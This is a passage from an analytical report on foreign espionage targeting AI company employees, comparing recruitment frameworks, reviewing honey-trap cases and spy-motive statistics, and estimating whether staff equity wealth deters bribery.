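Authority matters because an agent wants to feel that a capable organisation stands behind the officer, and because the officer knows more about the dangers. Cialdini relied heavily on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. In the best-known version, about two-thirds of participants gave a stranger what they had been told were the strongest electric shocks available. Jerry Burger found similar obedience in a milder version in 2009. But the psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's records that many participants had doubted the shocks were real. Milgram's experimenter was also in the same room as the participants, whereas an agent may see a case officer only a few times a year.

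Scarcity makes things more attractive, and Burkett thinks that a chance that may soon disappear can push someone who has only talked about their beliefs to act on them. He mentions the "Romeo and Juliet effect", in which people want something more once they can't have it. The name comes from a 1972 study that found couples grew more in love when their parents interfered. When Colleen Sinclair and colleagues revisited the question in 2014, they found that disapproval was associated with weaker relationships. Scarcity may still work on shoppers, but the Romeo and Juliet effect is a poor example of it.

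Commitment and consistency refer to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Once a contact has handed over something harmless but not public, such as an internal telephone directory, Burkett expects them to agree more easily to the next request. His main evidence comes from the Korean War. Chinese captors got American airmen to write that life at home wasn't perfect, then to expand on and defend what they had written. Some of the airmen eventually claimed on film to have dropped germ bombs.

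Burkett says the captors achieved this without threats or torture. But Albert Biderman, whose study he cites, listed isolation, exhaustion and threats among the captors' methods, so the airmen were not simply trying to be consistent. A related theory predicts that people who freely choose to argue against their own opinion will change their minds more than people who have no choice. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues tested this in dozens of laboratories and did not find that difference.

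Spy cases support the consistency principle better than the case of the airmen does, because Ames and Klaus Fuchs both gave away far more than they had first intended. But Ames was still being paid and Fuchs still believed in Soviet policy, so consistency may not have been the main reason they gave away more.

Liking is the principle closest to friendship. People tend to like those who resemble or praise them, and Burkett wants the agent to feel that the officer may be the only person who truly understands him. Matthew Montoya and colleagues pooled hundreds of studies in 2008 and found that believing someone is similar to oneself predicts attraction more reliably than actual similarity does. This helps a recruiter because he can invent a shared background.

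Social proof means taking other people's behaviour as a guide to what is right, especially in unfamiliar situations. Burkett admits that spying offers little of it, since agents can't see one another, though an officer can mention others who made the same choice. Cialdini later helped show that hotel guests reused their towels more often when they read on a card that most guests did. German researchers failed to reproduce this result in 2014, but a later pooled analysis of the studies supported the effect.

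Some evidence supports these principles as descriptions of everyday persuasion, but the experiments mostly involved small, lawful requests, such as spending an afternoon at the zoo. Espionage is a much more serious request. Burkett calls RASCLS more effective than MICE, but he doesn't compare officers trained in the two approaches. He also says that the CIA's best recruiters already use the principles without realising it, which would mean that RASCLS describes a skill they already have.

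### Two kinds of honey trap

A honey trap uses romance or sex to gain a target's trust or material for blackmail. The historian Calder Walton, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sex and secrets* (2026), distinguishes between compromising a target sexually and then blackmailing them, and cultivating a target through a long romance. The first kind, such as the KGB's blackmail of John Vassall, fits easily under coercion in MICE.

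East Germany's security service, the Stasi, specialised in cultivating sources. Its "Romeo" officers courted women who worked as secretaries, interpreters and civil servants in the West. One of them, Roland Gandt, told a civil servant that he worked for Danish intelligence. She gave him high-level NATO documents for 12 years. When she had doubts and wanted to talk to a priest, he arranged for someone to pose as one and hear her confession. According to the historian Nigel West, she was told that her spying was in NATO's best interests.

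None of the MICE motives (money, ideology, coercion and ego) clearly fits her case. She was not blackmailed, and she thought she was helping her own side. Liking, the authority of an allied service and the approval of a supposed priest fit much better. But the case doesn't prove that affection always keeps people spying longer than fear does, because Vassall, who was blackmailed, also spied for about seven years.

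### The engineer at the gym

The most detailed recent account of an approach to an AI researcher comes from The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026). IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises it. An engineer in Google's AI division, speaking anonymously, said a woman approached him earlier in the year at an Equinox gym in New York and told him she came from a small Californian town near where he grew up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

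Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, an Italian summary of the same report, adds that she said she shared his interest in climbing. In this version he turned down an invitation to dinner and met her again the next day near his hotel.

Applying MICE means asking what the engineer needed, believed, feared or resented, and the published account does not say. The woman did not offer money or discuss politics, and nothing suggests that he was unhappy at Google. The closest matches are ego, if her interest flattered him, and coercion, if she hoped for a sexual encounter that someone could later use against him. Both are guesses. MICE is useful here mainly as a reminder that the approach could have led to blackmail, which a friendly conversation about climbing does not suggest.

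RASCLS focuses on the woman. Her home town and hobby both made her seem similar to him, which is a simple example of liking. If she suggested lunch after he had refused dinner, she was also making a smaller request, as the boy scout did, but the two summaries don't make the order of events clear. The account doesn't mention a gift, a claim to authority or what other people were doing. She had not asked him for any secrets, so at most this was the stage when a recruiter gets to know someone.

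RASCLS explains more of the known details, but it can't show that she was a spy. Climbers from neighbouring towns do meet in gyms, and many friendships and love affairs begin that way. The engineer became suspicious because of the number of coincidences. Google's security team may have had other evidence, but none is public. Neither framework explains why she would have chosen him, which probably depended on what he knew.

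### What AI companies told their staff

The Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI's training, carried by Mint, relies mostly on unnamed people familiar with the training. In the playground scenario, the spy poses as a fellow parent. In RASCLS terms this is liking again, because the spy and the employee seem to share a stage of life, and it can work even if nothing is wrong with the employee.

Another story from the training fits MICE better. A foreign service supposedly sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he declined, it sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. The lesson is that spies keep trying until they find a person's weakness. The story has no date or name, so nobody outside the company can check whether it happened.

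OpenAI's other advice depends on neither framework. It tells staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. A spokesperson said only that OpenAI has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and related areas.

According to IANS, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's advice to staff in 2026 ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Avoiding strangers would defeat much of the purpose of going to a conference. Some companies also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a rule would be unfair to them and do little good, because the Stasi's Romeo agents pursued women, and a married person has more to fear if an affair is exposed.

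AI companies are also recruiting people who have worked in intelligence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. These hires should recognise a careful recruitment attempt more readily than most engineers, though they may also be more likely to mistake an ordinary friendship for one.

A member of Google's security team told The New York Times that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year. Key4biz reports that many targeted staff in the AI division. Without a starting number, the estimate could mean a rise from five cases to nine or from 100 to 190. The security team is well placed to notice a real increase, but the estimate counts suspected cases, which could also rise because people recently trained to spot honey traps are more likely to report them.

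### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The most famous alleged honey trap of 2026 involves Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI. He allegedly had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported that US intelligence had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. Interia GeekWeek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń* describes an allegation that she was in regular contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. It adds that evidence shown to congressional staff raised doubts about whether a foreign service had directed events.

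The Chinese government denies the allegation. Nvidia said it had found nothing to suggest that company secrets reached China. In November the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the FBI was investigating and the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run outlet.

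Jensen Huang lost his post in November but was back in it by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he admitted being unfaithful to his wife but said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or believed she was a spy. He also said the US government had never briefed him about her.

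Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, during the period when Huang said he was having the affair. He told senators that he learned of the ban only later. According to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were about how he had put profit ahead of national security, not about whom he had slept with.

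Even if the allegation is true, it is a poor guide to researchers. A chief executive may be able to influence which customers get scarce chips, so a close relationship with him could be valuable even if he never revealed a secret. An engineer has no such power, so a spy would want what the engineer knows.

### Reasons to doubt the stories

Walton makes the best case for caution. He points out that famous successes reveal little about the approaches that failed, and that seducing someone is different from turning them into a dependable source. An affair may produce gossip but no documents. He would want evidence of who was directing whom, what access they gained and what information they passed on before calling it espionage. By that standard, neither the gym approach nor the Nvidia affair has been shown to be espionage.

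He cites Mata Hari, the Dutch dancer whom France executed for spying during the First World War, as a historical warning. She became a legend, though there is little evidence that she achieved much as a spy. The Nvidia story may be becoming a similar legend. In the opinion article *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, Isackson (2026) calls the honey-trap account "unsubstantiated" and thinks it distracts from chip smuggling and the way the AI industry finances itself.

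Many of the people who describe honey traps in Silicon Valley have a reason to make them sound common. Euromaidan Press's *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists* (2025) relies on Alia Roza, who says Russia trained her to seduce targets. She now works as a coach in Los Angeles and is writing a book and making a documentary about "sexual espionage" in the technology industry. By her own account, her missions were in Europe and Britain, so she isn't a first-hand witness to what happens in California.

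A wave of stories about "sex warfare" in October 2025 began with The Times of London. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* describes the evidence behind them. James Mulvenon, who works for a risk consultancy, said he was receiving many LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women and that two Chinese women had tried to get into a conference without invitations. An unnamed former counter-intelligence officer described a Russian operative who had married an American aerospace worker, and called such long operations "so prevalent". But LinkedIn has many fake accounts run by ordinary fraudsters, and one marriage can't show how common such marriages are. The story also encourages people to suspect Asian women in general, and jokes about billionaires' wives soon followed.

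Official figures don't settle whether relationships matter more than motives. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, up from more than 2,700. Yet reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. The agency covers defence contractors and universities with security clearances, not AI companies in particular, and its figures don't show how many attempts involved romance.

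The Stasi ran honey traps systematically, and a service that wanted AI secrets would have good reason to try them. But the sceptics argue that the public evidence can't show how often honey traps happen. If employees start to treat every friendly stranger as a spy, they will lose friendships, and women in the industry will face more suspicion.

### What RASCLS adds to MICE

People who work against spies still tend to talk in terms of weaknesses. In *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026), Horace Frank, who oversaw intelligence for the Los Angeles police, lists "sex, money, ego and ambition". Burkett's framework is useful only if it helps people predict something they could not predict from such a list.

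Burkett's own examples give his view mixed support. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began selling secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. His case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped him look good at his job and encouraged his anger at how the state had treated Russian peasants. These details make it believable that Popov was loyal to Kisevalter as well as dependent on the money. With Ames, however, Burkett classifies the steady payments from the KGB as commitment and consistency. This relabels a financial motive, and a framework this flexible can explain almost any case after the event.

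RASCLS does make one useful prediction that MICE does not, which is that favours and friendliness usually come before the important request, and that requests grow. MICE doesn't predict the order of events because it only lists motives. The Saudi aide gave Ahmad Abouammo a luxury watch before Abouammo began looking up the private details of Twitter users. The Canadian study groups offered company and a shared cause long before anyone asked for secrets.

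But a relationship doesn't guarantee that recruitment will succeed. Before Egor Kriuchkov offered the Tesla employee money, he paid to take him and some colleagues on a weekend trip to Lake Tahoe, according to the FBI's complaint. The employee knew Kriuchkov and had accepted the trip, but he still reported the offer.

RASCLS is weakest at explaining volunteers such as Ames, John Walker, Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who decided to offer secrets before a foreign officer could befriend them. Only debt, greed or belief explains why they made contact.

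For someone who is approached, though, RASCLS is the more practical of the two. An AI engineer may not know which of their weaknesses a stranger has noticed, but can notice an unexpected favour, a string of coincidences or questions that keep getting closer to confidential work. A company can teach staff to recognise these signs without examining anyone's debts, politics or love life. Most people who do a favour or share a hobby want nothing improper, so it makes sense to report a new friend when they start asking about confidential work or ask to keep the contact secret.

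## What collections of espionage cases show about motive

Several researchers have collected every espionage case they could find and recorded a motive for each, because a few famous volunteers, such as Klaus Fuchs and Aldrich Ames, can't show how common volunteering is or how many spies act mainly for money. In their counts, money is the most common motive, belief is second and coercion is far behind, though the gap between money and belief is much less certain than it looks.

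### Whom the researchers counted

Taylor and Snow's figure of 55.4 per cent for money comes from a database of 139 Americans whom the government charged with spying during the Cold War or just after it. They used public information and assigned each person one primary motive. They counted people who spied to get money under that motive even if the FBI arrested them before they were paid. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer with serious debts, offered radar secrets for $25,000 to an undercover FBI agent he thought was a KGB officer.

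The fullest American collection of espionage cases belongs to PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre that studies how to keep staff trustworthy. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed its records on 209 American citizens. Most had been convicted of spying or a related crime, but she also included people who had defected, died or struck a plea bargain, if the evidence was clear. She divided them into three groups by when they began spying. Coders read press reports, books and other published sources, then ranked each person's motives as primary, secondary or tertiary. Herbig calls these rankings subjective because the coders did not interview the spies.

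The Swedish Defence Research Agency has published two studies of espionage in Europe. The first covers 2010 to 2021 and identified 62 people, 42 of whom had been convicted, according to the agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). Jonsson (2024) developed it into a journal article, *Espionage by Europeans*. The second study covers 70 people convicted between 2008 and 2024. The researchers used open sources from 20 countries and interviewed prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases and China behind six.

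Collections of Chinese espionage cases should be the most relevant, since the victims are so often companies. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American intelligence official, has gathered hundreds of cases, but lists of this kind tend to count operations, which often involve intelligence officers and hackers as well as insiders. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) describes an American indictment of ten people over the theft of aircraft-engine technology from French and American companies. Most were intelligence officers or hackers, though two worked for the French company. MICE explains little about intelligence officers, because stealing secrets is their job. There seem to be no motive percentages for Chinese economic espionage comparable to Herbig's.

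### Money, loyalty and resentment

The table gives each person's main motive, except in the European column. "Divided loyalties" is Herbig's term for putting another country or cause before the United States. It covers communism and terrorist sympathies as well as attachment to a homeland. "Ingratiation" means giving secrets to please someone whose approval the person wants, such as a friend or lover.

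| | Taylor and Snow, Cold War | Herbig, began 1947–79 | Herbig, began 1980–89 | Herbig, began 1990–2015 | Swedish study, 2008–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 139 | 68 | 74 | 67 | 70 |
| Money | 55% | 44% | 63% | 37% | More than half received money |
| Ideology or divided loyalties | 24% | 22% | 18% | 35% | – |
| Disgruntlement | 3% | 17% | 7% | 15% | – |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 7% | 9% | 10% | – |
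| Coercion | 3% (four blackmail cases) | 7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Volunteered | – | 51% | 64% | 59% | – |

Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that researchers found motives in line with MICE and that more than half of the spies received money. An unsigned summary on the website breached.company puts the number at 41 of 70. These figures measure payment rather than motive, and some of the 41 may have spied mainly for another reason.

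The first two American collections cover many of the same people, and Taylor and Snow acknowledge that they depended on PERSEREC's work. Because of this overlap, comparing the collections can show how much the coders' judgement matters. In Herbig's first two groups combined, money was the main motive for 54 per cent, almost exactly Taylor and Snow's figure. But disgruntlement was the main motive for 12 per cent in Herbig's data and 2.9 per cent in Taylor and Snow's.

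Resentment is harder to identify as a motive than money, which can be as plain as a demand for $25,000. Daniel Richardson, a soldier, tried to sell defence information to the Soviet embassy shortly after the army demoted him for being late. One coder could reasonably record his motive as money and another as revenge. Taylor and Snow's 2.9 per cent for grievance represents only four people, so coding four more such cases as revenge would double it. A low count therefore doesn't refute the view that grievance drives espionage.

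The most striking change in Herbig's figures is the fall in money's share as a motive, from 63 to 37 per cent. Over the same period, the share for divided loyalties rose from 18 to 35 per cent. In the latest group, money accounts for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep their ties to other countries, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. She also notes that the later cases cover a wider range of crimes. Traditional spying, usually the passing of classified material to a foreign government, made up 95 per cent of cases in the 1980s and 78 per cent after 1990. The rest included leaks to the public and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Someone who leaks documents to a newspaper probably does not do it for money, so including leakers lowers money's share even if it motivates traditional spies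 as often as before.

Herbig's summary gives a much lower figure, that money was a motive for 28 per cent of the latest group, but this is money's share of all the motives recorded. Coders recorded 134 motives among 67 people, and 37 of those motives were money. If each person counts once, 37 of the 67 people, or 55 per cent, had money among their motives.

### People with several reasons

Two-thirds of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group had more than one motive, compared with about a third of the earliest group. In the latest group, only seven spied for money alone, and nine from divided loyalties alone.

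In 2006, for example, Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was collecting information for a Chinese official. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas, covered his gambling there and offered him a future partnership in a defence consulting firm. Kuo first asked for openly available reports and only later for restricted ones, and he told Bergersen that everything was going to Taiwan. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo tucking a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 57 months.

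The same facts fit three descriptions of Bergersen's motives. Herbig puts money first, followed by the wish to please Kuo and the hope of recognition. Bergersen denied that money was the reason and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. Burkett could point to the gifts, the friendship and the growing requests.

Secondary motives therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. Recognition was the main motive for only one person in the latest group but was present in 18, or 27 per cent. Ingratiation was the main motive for seven and present in 22, about a third. These figures give some support to people who stress wounded pride or personal relationships. Both commonly seem to help someone go through with spying, but they rarely seem to be enough by themselves. However, coders had more published material about some recent cases, which made it easier to find a second or third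 motive.

### Volunteers and recruits

Herbig could tell whether the person volunteered or was recruited in 207 cases. Of these people, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, just over a quarter of the 207, while friends recruited 22 and relatives eight.

Most of these people had a motive and decided to spy before any outsider used debt, belief or fear to influence them, and then they looked for a buyer. This is a serious problem for any theory that starts with a recruiter. Outside influence still mattered afterwards, as it did with Ames. But a company that trains its staff only to notice suspicious strangers would miss the more common case, in which the person volunteers. It would also miss many recruits, since 11 of the 27 in the latest group came in through a friend or relative.

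The true share of volunteers is probably lower, because volunteers are easier to catch. The FBI watched the Soviet embassy and its telephones. Taylor and Snow found at least 16 people since 1976 who had phoned or walked in with an offer, and in every case FBI agents posed as the buyer and then arrested the seller. One would-be spy threw a package of secret papers over the embassy wall. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire brigade. Trained officers advise the people they recruit on how to avoid such mistakes.

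This probably affects the 1980s figures most. Herbig describes many young servicemen in that decade who wanted quick cash and had little idea how to get it. Investigators stopped 39 per cent of the group before they could pass anything on. Taylor and Snow credit a 1978 law that set up a secret court to approve wiretaps in national security cases. Excluding defectors, the share of spies caught at their first attempt rose from 23 per cent before the law to 38 per cent afterwards. Money may therefore be such a common motive in the 1980s cases partly because the FBI was newly able to catch amateurs who were selling secrets.

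### What the collections miss

All these researchers counted only people whom the authorities had identified, and how many spies they missed depends partly on the country. Of the 70 people in the Swedish study, Estonian courts convicted 19 and German courts eight, although Germany has about sixty times as many inhabitants. Estonia also supplied half the cases in the earlier study. The Geopost's *Out of the Shadows Europe Exposes Its Russian Spies* reports that the researchers attribute this mainly to Estonia's willingness to expose and convict spies. Fitzwilliam (2024), in *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies*, likewise contrasts the Baltic states and Finland with more reticent governments elsewhere.

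Differences in how readily countries prosecute spies affect the count of motives as well as the count of spies. According to breached.company, historical and cultural ties to Russia often matter in eastern Europe, while western cases more often involve money or dissatisfaction. If Germany prosecuted as readily as Estonia, money might account for a larger share of European cases, even if people's reasons for spying hadn't changed.

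Evidence about motive also tends to come from people with an interest in the answer. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because spies judge themselves generously after their arrest. For some spies, though, the only evidence is their own later explanation. A person who sold secrets may claim a noble cause. Someone who acted under threat may tell the court in the hope of a shorter sentence, or may keep quiet if relatives are still in danger. Prosecutors emphasise whatever they can document.

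Money is the easiest motive to document. A bank transfer or an expensive house can start an investigation, and both make good evidence at trial. Belief may leave no evidence except old conversations. If an official coerces someone by threatening their mother in person at her home, there may be no trace that a foreign investigator could find.

Evidence that a spy was paid can mislead about motive. Taylor and Snow write that intelligence officers learn to bring money into the relationship as soon as possible, because a payment with a signed receipt resembles a contract. An officer would therefore also try to pay someone who spies out of ideology. A lack of payment can mislead too. In Herbig's latest group, 68 per cent received nothing, although money was the main motive for 37 per cent, so some presumably wanted money but never got any.

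### How detection can change the result

Suppose, for example, that 200 people have passed on secrets, 100 for money and 100 because they feared for a relative. Investigators catch 40 of those who were paid, by following the payments, but only 10 of those who feared for a relative. A researcher who collects the 50 known cases will find that money was the motive in 80 per cent of them, although the two motives were equally common.

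Now suppose five of the ten frightened people had also accepted money, and the coders recorded money as their main motive. Money would then account for 45 of the 50 cases, or 90 per cent.

The number of known cases for each motive equals the number of people who spied for that reason multiplied by the fraction whom investigators caught. Taylor and Snow's data include 77 people who spied for money and 33 who spied for ideology. The two motives would have been equally common among all actual spies if investigators were about 2.3 times as likely to catch someone who spied for money, which seems quite possible. In Herbig's latest group the two motives are already nearly level, so almost no difference in detection would be needed for them to have been equally common.

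Taylor and Snow found only four blackmail cases. For blackmail to be as common a motive as money, investigators would have to be about 19 times as likely to catch people who spied for money. Fear does make coerced spies harder to catch, but a difference that large is hard to believe. Herbig's coders found coercion, even as a minor motive, in only two of the 67 latest cases. This is the best statistical evidence against the view that coercion is the main danger.

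These collections are weaker evidence about a particular engineer whose parents live under a government that wants AI secrets. An intelligence service can threaten relatives only if it can reach them, and probably few of the American servicemen who spied during the Cold War had family in Moscow. Coercion could be rare overall but still a serious risk for the people it can be used on. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who discussed the Swedish study with Science Norway, thinks money and excitement matter most in recruitment. But he also describes many cases in Ukraine where people had to cooperate, some because of family ties to Russia.

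### Applying the figures to AI companies

Most of the people in these collections worked for governments, and many were soldiers. Taylor and Snow found that 71 per cent of the enlisted personnel spied solely for money, but junior military pay was poor at the time, so the figure is a bad basis for predicting what a well-paid engineer will do.

AI companies also lack the security clearance system that most of the earlier spies had passed through. The later American cases are a little closer to the situation at these companies, since 44 per cent of Herbig's latest group held no current clearance. Those without one relied on accomplices, memory, theft or documents they had kept, and some passed on material that was never classified. An AI employee could do the same. But Herbig's group also includes people who reported on immigrant communities or exported restricted equipment, and their motives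 may have little in common with a researcher's.

One European case is more similar. Alexey Nikiforov, a Russian, finished his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark and took a job with a green-technology company. According to ICDS (2024), an Estonian research centre, he gave sensitive company information to an intelligence officer at the Russian embassy, who paid him in cash. A Danish court convicted him of espionage. The payments don't show whether money was his main motive, and ICDS warns that it is hard to know what really happened in most such cases.

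Someone who steals a military code usually has to find a foreign government to buy it, but people who steal trade secrets can often use them at a new employer or to start a company. The CERT studies of corporate insiders found such plans behind many thefts. A collection that includes only spies leaves out most of these people. The legal label on a case can also change. Linwei Ding would appear in a list of economic-espionage convictions compiled in July 2026 but not in one compiled that September, though his conduct and motives were the same.

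A company can't use any of these collections to identify which employees are likely to spy. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever betray it. Their figures give the share of known spies who wanted money, but not how likely someone who wants money is to become a spy, and nearly everyone at an AI company wants money.

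## Whether wealth protects AI staff from bribery

Many people at AI companies already have more money than most spies were ever paid. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and by one estimate more than half its staff now hold equity worth over $10 million. Moscow paid Aldrich Ames about $2.5 million over nine years. Such wealth gives some protection against bribery, but the degree depends on how much of it staff would lose if they sold secrets, and on whether they expect anyone to notice.

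### What AI staff earn and own

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). Staff options and other share awards covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees at the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

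The typical employee holds much less than that average. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. On those figures, the median employee holds a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

Another research firm, Sacra, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have more than $1 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Much of the gap is probably because Sacra counted only vested equity, the shares and options people have already earned by staying long enough. Both firms relied on models because Anthropic's filing does not show what most individuals own.

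An employee's wealth depends more on when they joined than on their rank. Options that Anthropic granted in 2024 let employees buy shares at an average of $1.30. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock that year would have about $66 million once it vests, according to a New York Times analysis in Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. But Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four-fifths of its current staff joined later and paid more for their shares.

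OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on the company to arrange share sales. In 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion (Walter 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*). Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in November 2024. By November 2026 investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

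Salaries are high too. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that this is the monthly cost per person, though a company's staff costs often include share awards as well as cash. The table adds salary figures from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* and Khaleej Times. For comparison, it includes the wages Wired reported in 2025 for contractors who rate Google's AI answers, and the stipend the US National Institutes of Health set that year for new postdoctoral researchers.

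| Worker | Pay | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff" engineer at Anthropic, a senior grade | $350,000 to $850,000 a year | Yes |
| Administrative assistant who joined Anthropic in 2024 | $140,000 to $190,000 a year | Yes, a major part of total pay |
| Contractor rating Google's AI answers | About $18 to $32 an hour | Usually none |
| New postdoctoral researcher | About $62,000 a year | None |

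If equity protects a company against bribery, it does so for only some of the people who can reach its secrets. An assistant who joined Anthropic in 2024 may now be richer than a senior engineer who joined in 2026, and a contractor who works on the same products as both may have no equity to lose if dismissed.

### How large a bribe would have to be

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee would lose $2 million in unvested shares and $4 million in future pay if the company discovered that they had sold a secret. They have $6 million at stake. The expected loss is that sum multiplied by the chance of discovery, as the employee sees it:

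- At a 20 per cent chance, it is 0.20 × $6 million = $1.2 million.
- At a 2 per cent chance, it is 0.02 × $6 million = $120,000.

In purely financial terms, any bribe larger than the expected loss would leave the employee better off on average. If the employee also expected to lose the bribe when caught, the break-even bribe would rise to $1.5 million in the first case but only to about $122,000 in the second.

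The perceived chance of getting caught therefore matters as much as wealth. An employee with $60 million at stake who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of getting caught has the same expected loss, $1.2 million, as one with $6 million at stake who thinks the chance is 20 per cent. A company can't easily make its staff ten times richer, but it can tell them that it records who copies which files, and act when someone breaks the rules. Secret monitoring may catch a thief, but it won't deter one who doesn't know about it. In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin likewise concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does.

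People may also calculate the risk of discovery for one sale when they are starting a series. If each of 20 separate sales carries a 2 per cent risk, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 33 per cent, and the expected loss is about $2 million.

The calculation leaves out prison, which most people would pay a great deal to avoid, and conscience, which would lead plenty of employees to refuse any amount. It also leaves out attitude to risk. A cautious person would want far more than $120,000 to accept even a small chance of ruin, while someone who enjoys danger might want less. For most people these factors raise the price, perhaps far beyond anything a recruiter would offer, but they could lower it for someone who needs cash this month.

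### Wealth that an employee can lose

The example includes only money that depends on keeping the job. An employee who has sold $40 million of shares and put the money in government bonds can lose the job and still be rich, although a court might order them to pay damages or a fine. Someone with $3 million that vests next year could lose more by being fired.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times. The other $46 billion depended on people staying. A company that relies on equity to deter staff from taking bribes should look at the unvested portion, which shrinks over time unless the company makes new grants. The early employees who are richest on paper may be among those with the smallest share of their wealth left to vest.

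Savings can also protect employees by making a bribe less useful to them. A payment of $1 million adds 10% to a fortune of $10 million but multiplies savings of $100,000 by eleven. A rich employee is also less likely to have a mortgage or an overdue loan that a recruiter could offer to pay off.

Vesting also gives people a reason to stay with their employer. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would give up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The listing may weaken that incentive, a possibility raised in Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. More departures would matter for security because insiders in the CERT studies of corporate theft often took material within a month of resigning.

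The best researchers can also earn large sums legally. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to match that, and taking its money would carry the risk of prison. Few employees could get such an offer, but many could raise their pay by moving to a competitor.

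### Why rich employees might still accept

Paper wealth is hard to spend. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, most must arrange sales in advance, and many have to wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Someone with $5 million in shares could have sold only $500,000 on the first day, before tax, in a city where a typical home costs $1.7 million. Being short of cash is a weak reason for such a person to take a bribe, since a bank would probably lend to them. It matters more for someone with a debt they want to hide from the bank, their employer and their family, such as a gambling debt.

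Borrowing creates a different problem when most of a person's wealth is in one company. An employee whose Anthropic stake was worth $10 million when the shares opened at $111.50 had lost nearly $1.3 million by the close. The Albanian-language site Albeu reports that Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Staff can see their savings collapse through no fault of their own. Anyone who has borrowed heavily against shares may then have debts like those of an ordinary spy but still look wealthy to colleagues.

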